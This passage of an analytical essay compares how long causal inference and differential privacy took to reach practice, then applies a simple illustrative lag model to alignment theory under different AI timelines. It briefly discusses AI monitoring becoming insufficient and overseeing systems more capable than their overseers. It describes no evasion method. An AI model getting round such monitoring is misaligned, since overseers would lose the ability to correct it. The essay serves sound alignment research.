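| Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, 1971 | Support vector machine, 1992 | 21 |
| The do-operator, 1995 | SHAP's interventional option, about 2020 | 25 |

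The gap between privacy and the rest is too large to be explained by the choice of dates. The dates are debatable, since one could measure from an earlier paper or to a later product, and two of the uses were in research rather than in products.

### A forecast in two factors

A theory of alignment helps only if somebody uses it before the systems it concerns arrive. The chance of that is

P(used in time) = P(ever used) × P(lag ≤ time left, if ever used)

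Forecasters disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel put superhuman AI at about 2028, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations. These milestones differ, but the dates are roughly 2, 14 and 24 years after 2026.

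Suppose an unused theory has the same chance of being put to use each year. The chance that it is used within T years is then 1 − e^(−T/m), where m is the average lag in years. The three causal lags in the table average about 20 years, and the two for privacy average 5. The next table combines these averages with an invented 50% chance that the theory is ever used. All the results are illustrations, not estimates.

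| Time left | Average lag of 20 years, as with causality | Average lag of 5 years, as with privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 16% |
| 14 years | 25% | 47% |
| 24 years | 35% | 50% |

The less time is left before powerful AI, the more a theory's lag before use matters relative to its chance of ever being used. With 2 years left and an average lag of 20 years, making eventual use certain would raise the chance of use in time only from 5% to 10%, while cutting the lag to 5 years would raise it to 16%. With 24 years left, making eventual use certain would raise the chance from 35% to 70%, while the shorter lag would raise it only to 50%. Someone who expects powerful AI soon should therefore care less about which theory is deepest and more about which could be applied next year.

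The figures for causality are probably too optimistic over short periods, because none of its three uses came in under 17 years. With a 17-year lag, a theorem from 2026 would first be used in 2043, though one from 2014 would be used by 2031. The lags also come only from ideas that found a use. None of the company systems described earlier used a longer do-calculus derivation, 31 years after Pearl published the rules, and such cases should lower the estimated chance that a theorem is ever used.

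Some people in the field also see time as the main constraint. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that alignment work overall is 10% to 20% done and is not on course to be finished within its author's timeline.

### Would faster proofs help?

AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, on October 18, and had a computer-checked version the next day. If theorems about agency become that easy to prove, theorists could finish decades of planned work very soon.

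This would produce the theorem sooner, but the lags in the table begin after the theorem exists. Missing proofs seldom held causal methods back. After the completeness proofs of 2006, analysts still didn't know the right graph, and no proof can supply data on a confounder that nobody recorded.

Fast proofs would help more with negative results. Rosenfeld and colleagues published their proof that invariant risk minimization can fail about a year after the method appeared, and other researchers spent that year building on it. An AI system that found such a result in a day would have spared them that work. It could also search for versions of a theorem with weaker assumptions, which causal theory most needed. Since the same systems write code and run experiments, they may also shorten the engineering stage.

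A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from a definition of "agent", but not that the definition fits the systems people are worried about. If proofs become easy to produce, the selection problem could even get worse, because there would be many more correct theorems for each one that applies to anything.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Alignment theorists lack the checks that causal researchers had. Gordon and colleagues could compare an estimate of an advertisement's effect with a randomized experiment on the same campaign. Altair writes, "I can't do experiments on powerful agents, because they don't exist." His anonymous critic replies that humans and current AI models exist and take few resources to study, and MONA's test environments show that small-scale experiments on a specific failure are possible. Such experiments cannot show whether their results hold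 for a system far more capable than its overseers.

Mistakes in alignment may also do more harm. An advertiser who trusts a bad estimate loses money and can try again. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, many people in AI thought for most of the 2010s that alignment might have to succeed on the first attempt, though some researchers now believe most of the work is done. The article also gives an example of a problem that changed while people were studying it. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether AI could ever come to understand human values, when the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulations. Training on vast amounts of human text then became the dominant approach. A theory of agents that learn only from rewards might end up like the error bounds of statistical learning theory.

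Other differences favour alignment theory. Causal graphs had a strong competitor in A/B tests, which companies could usually run when they doubted their causal assumptions. Monitoring plays a similar role for AI systems today, but Farquhar and colleagues expect it to become insufficient as systems grow more capable. If they are right, the demand for guarantees will rise.

Alignment theory may also need far fewer users to have an effect. For causal graphs to change data science, thousands of teams would have had to learn them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI, and some of them employ alignment theorists. If one company applied a single result to one system at the right moment, that could justify the whole field, even if it barely showed up in a survey of practitioners.

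Finally, AI developers can sometimes build a system to satisfy a theorem's assumptions. Bing randomized its own reserves, the Census Bureau added its own noise, and MONA's designers chose which rewards to leave out of the objective, whereas an analyst of hospital records has to accept whatever the doctors did. This favours theories about things developers control, such as rewards, inputs and permissions. It helps much less with the central question of agent foundations, which is what goals a network has acquired in training.
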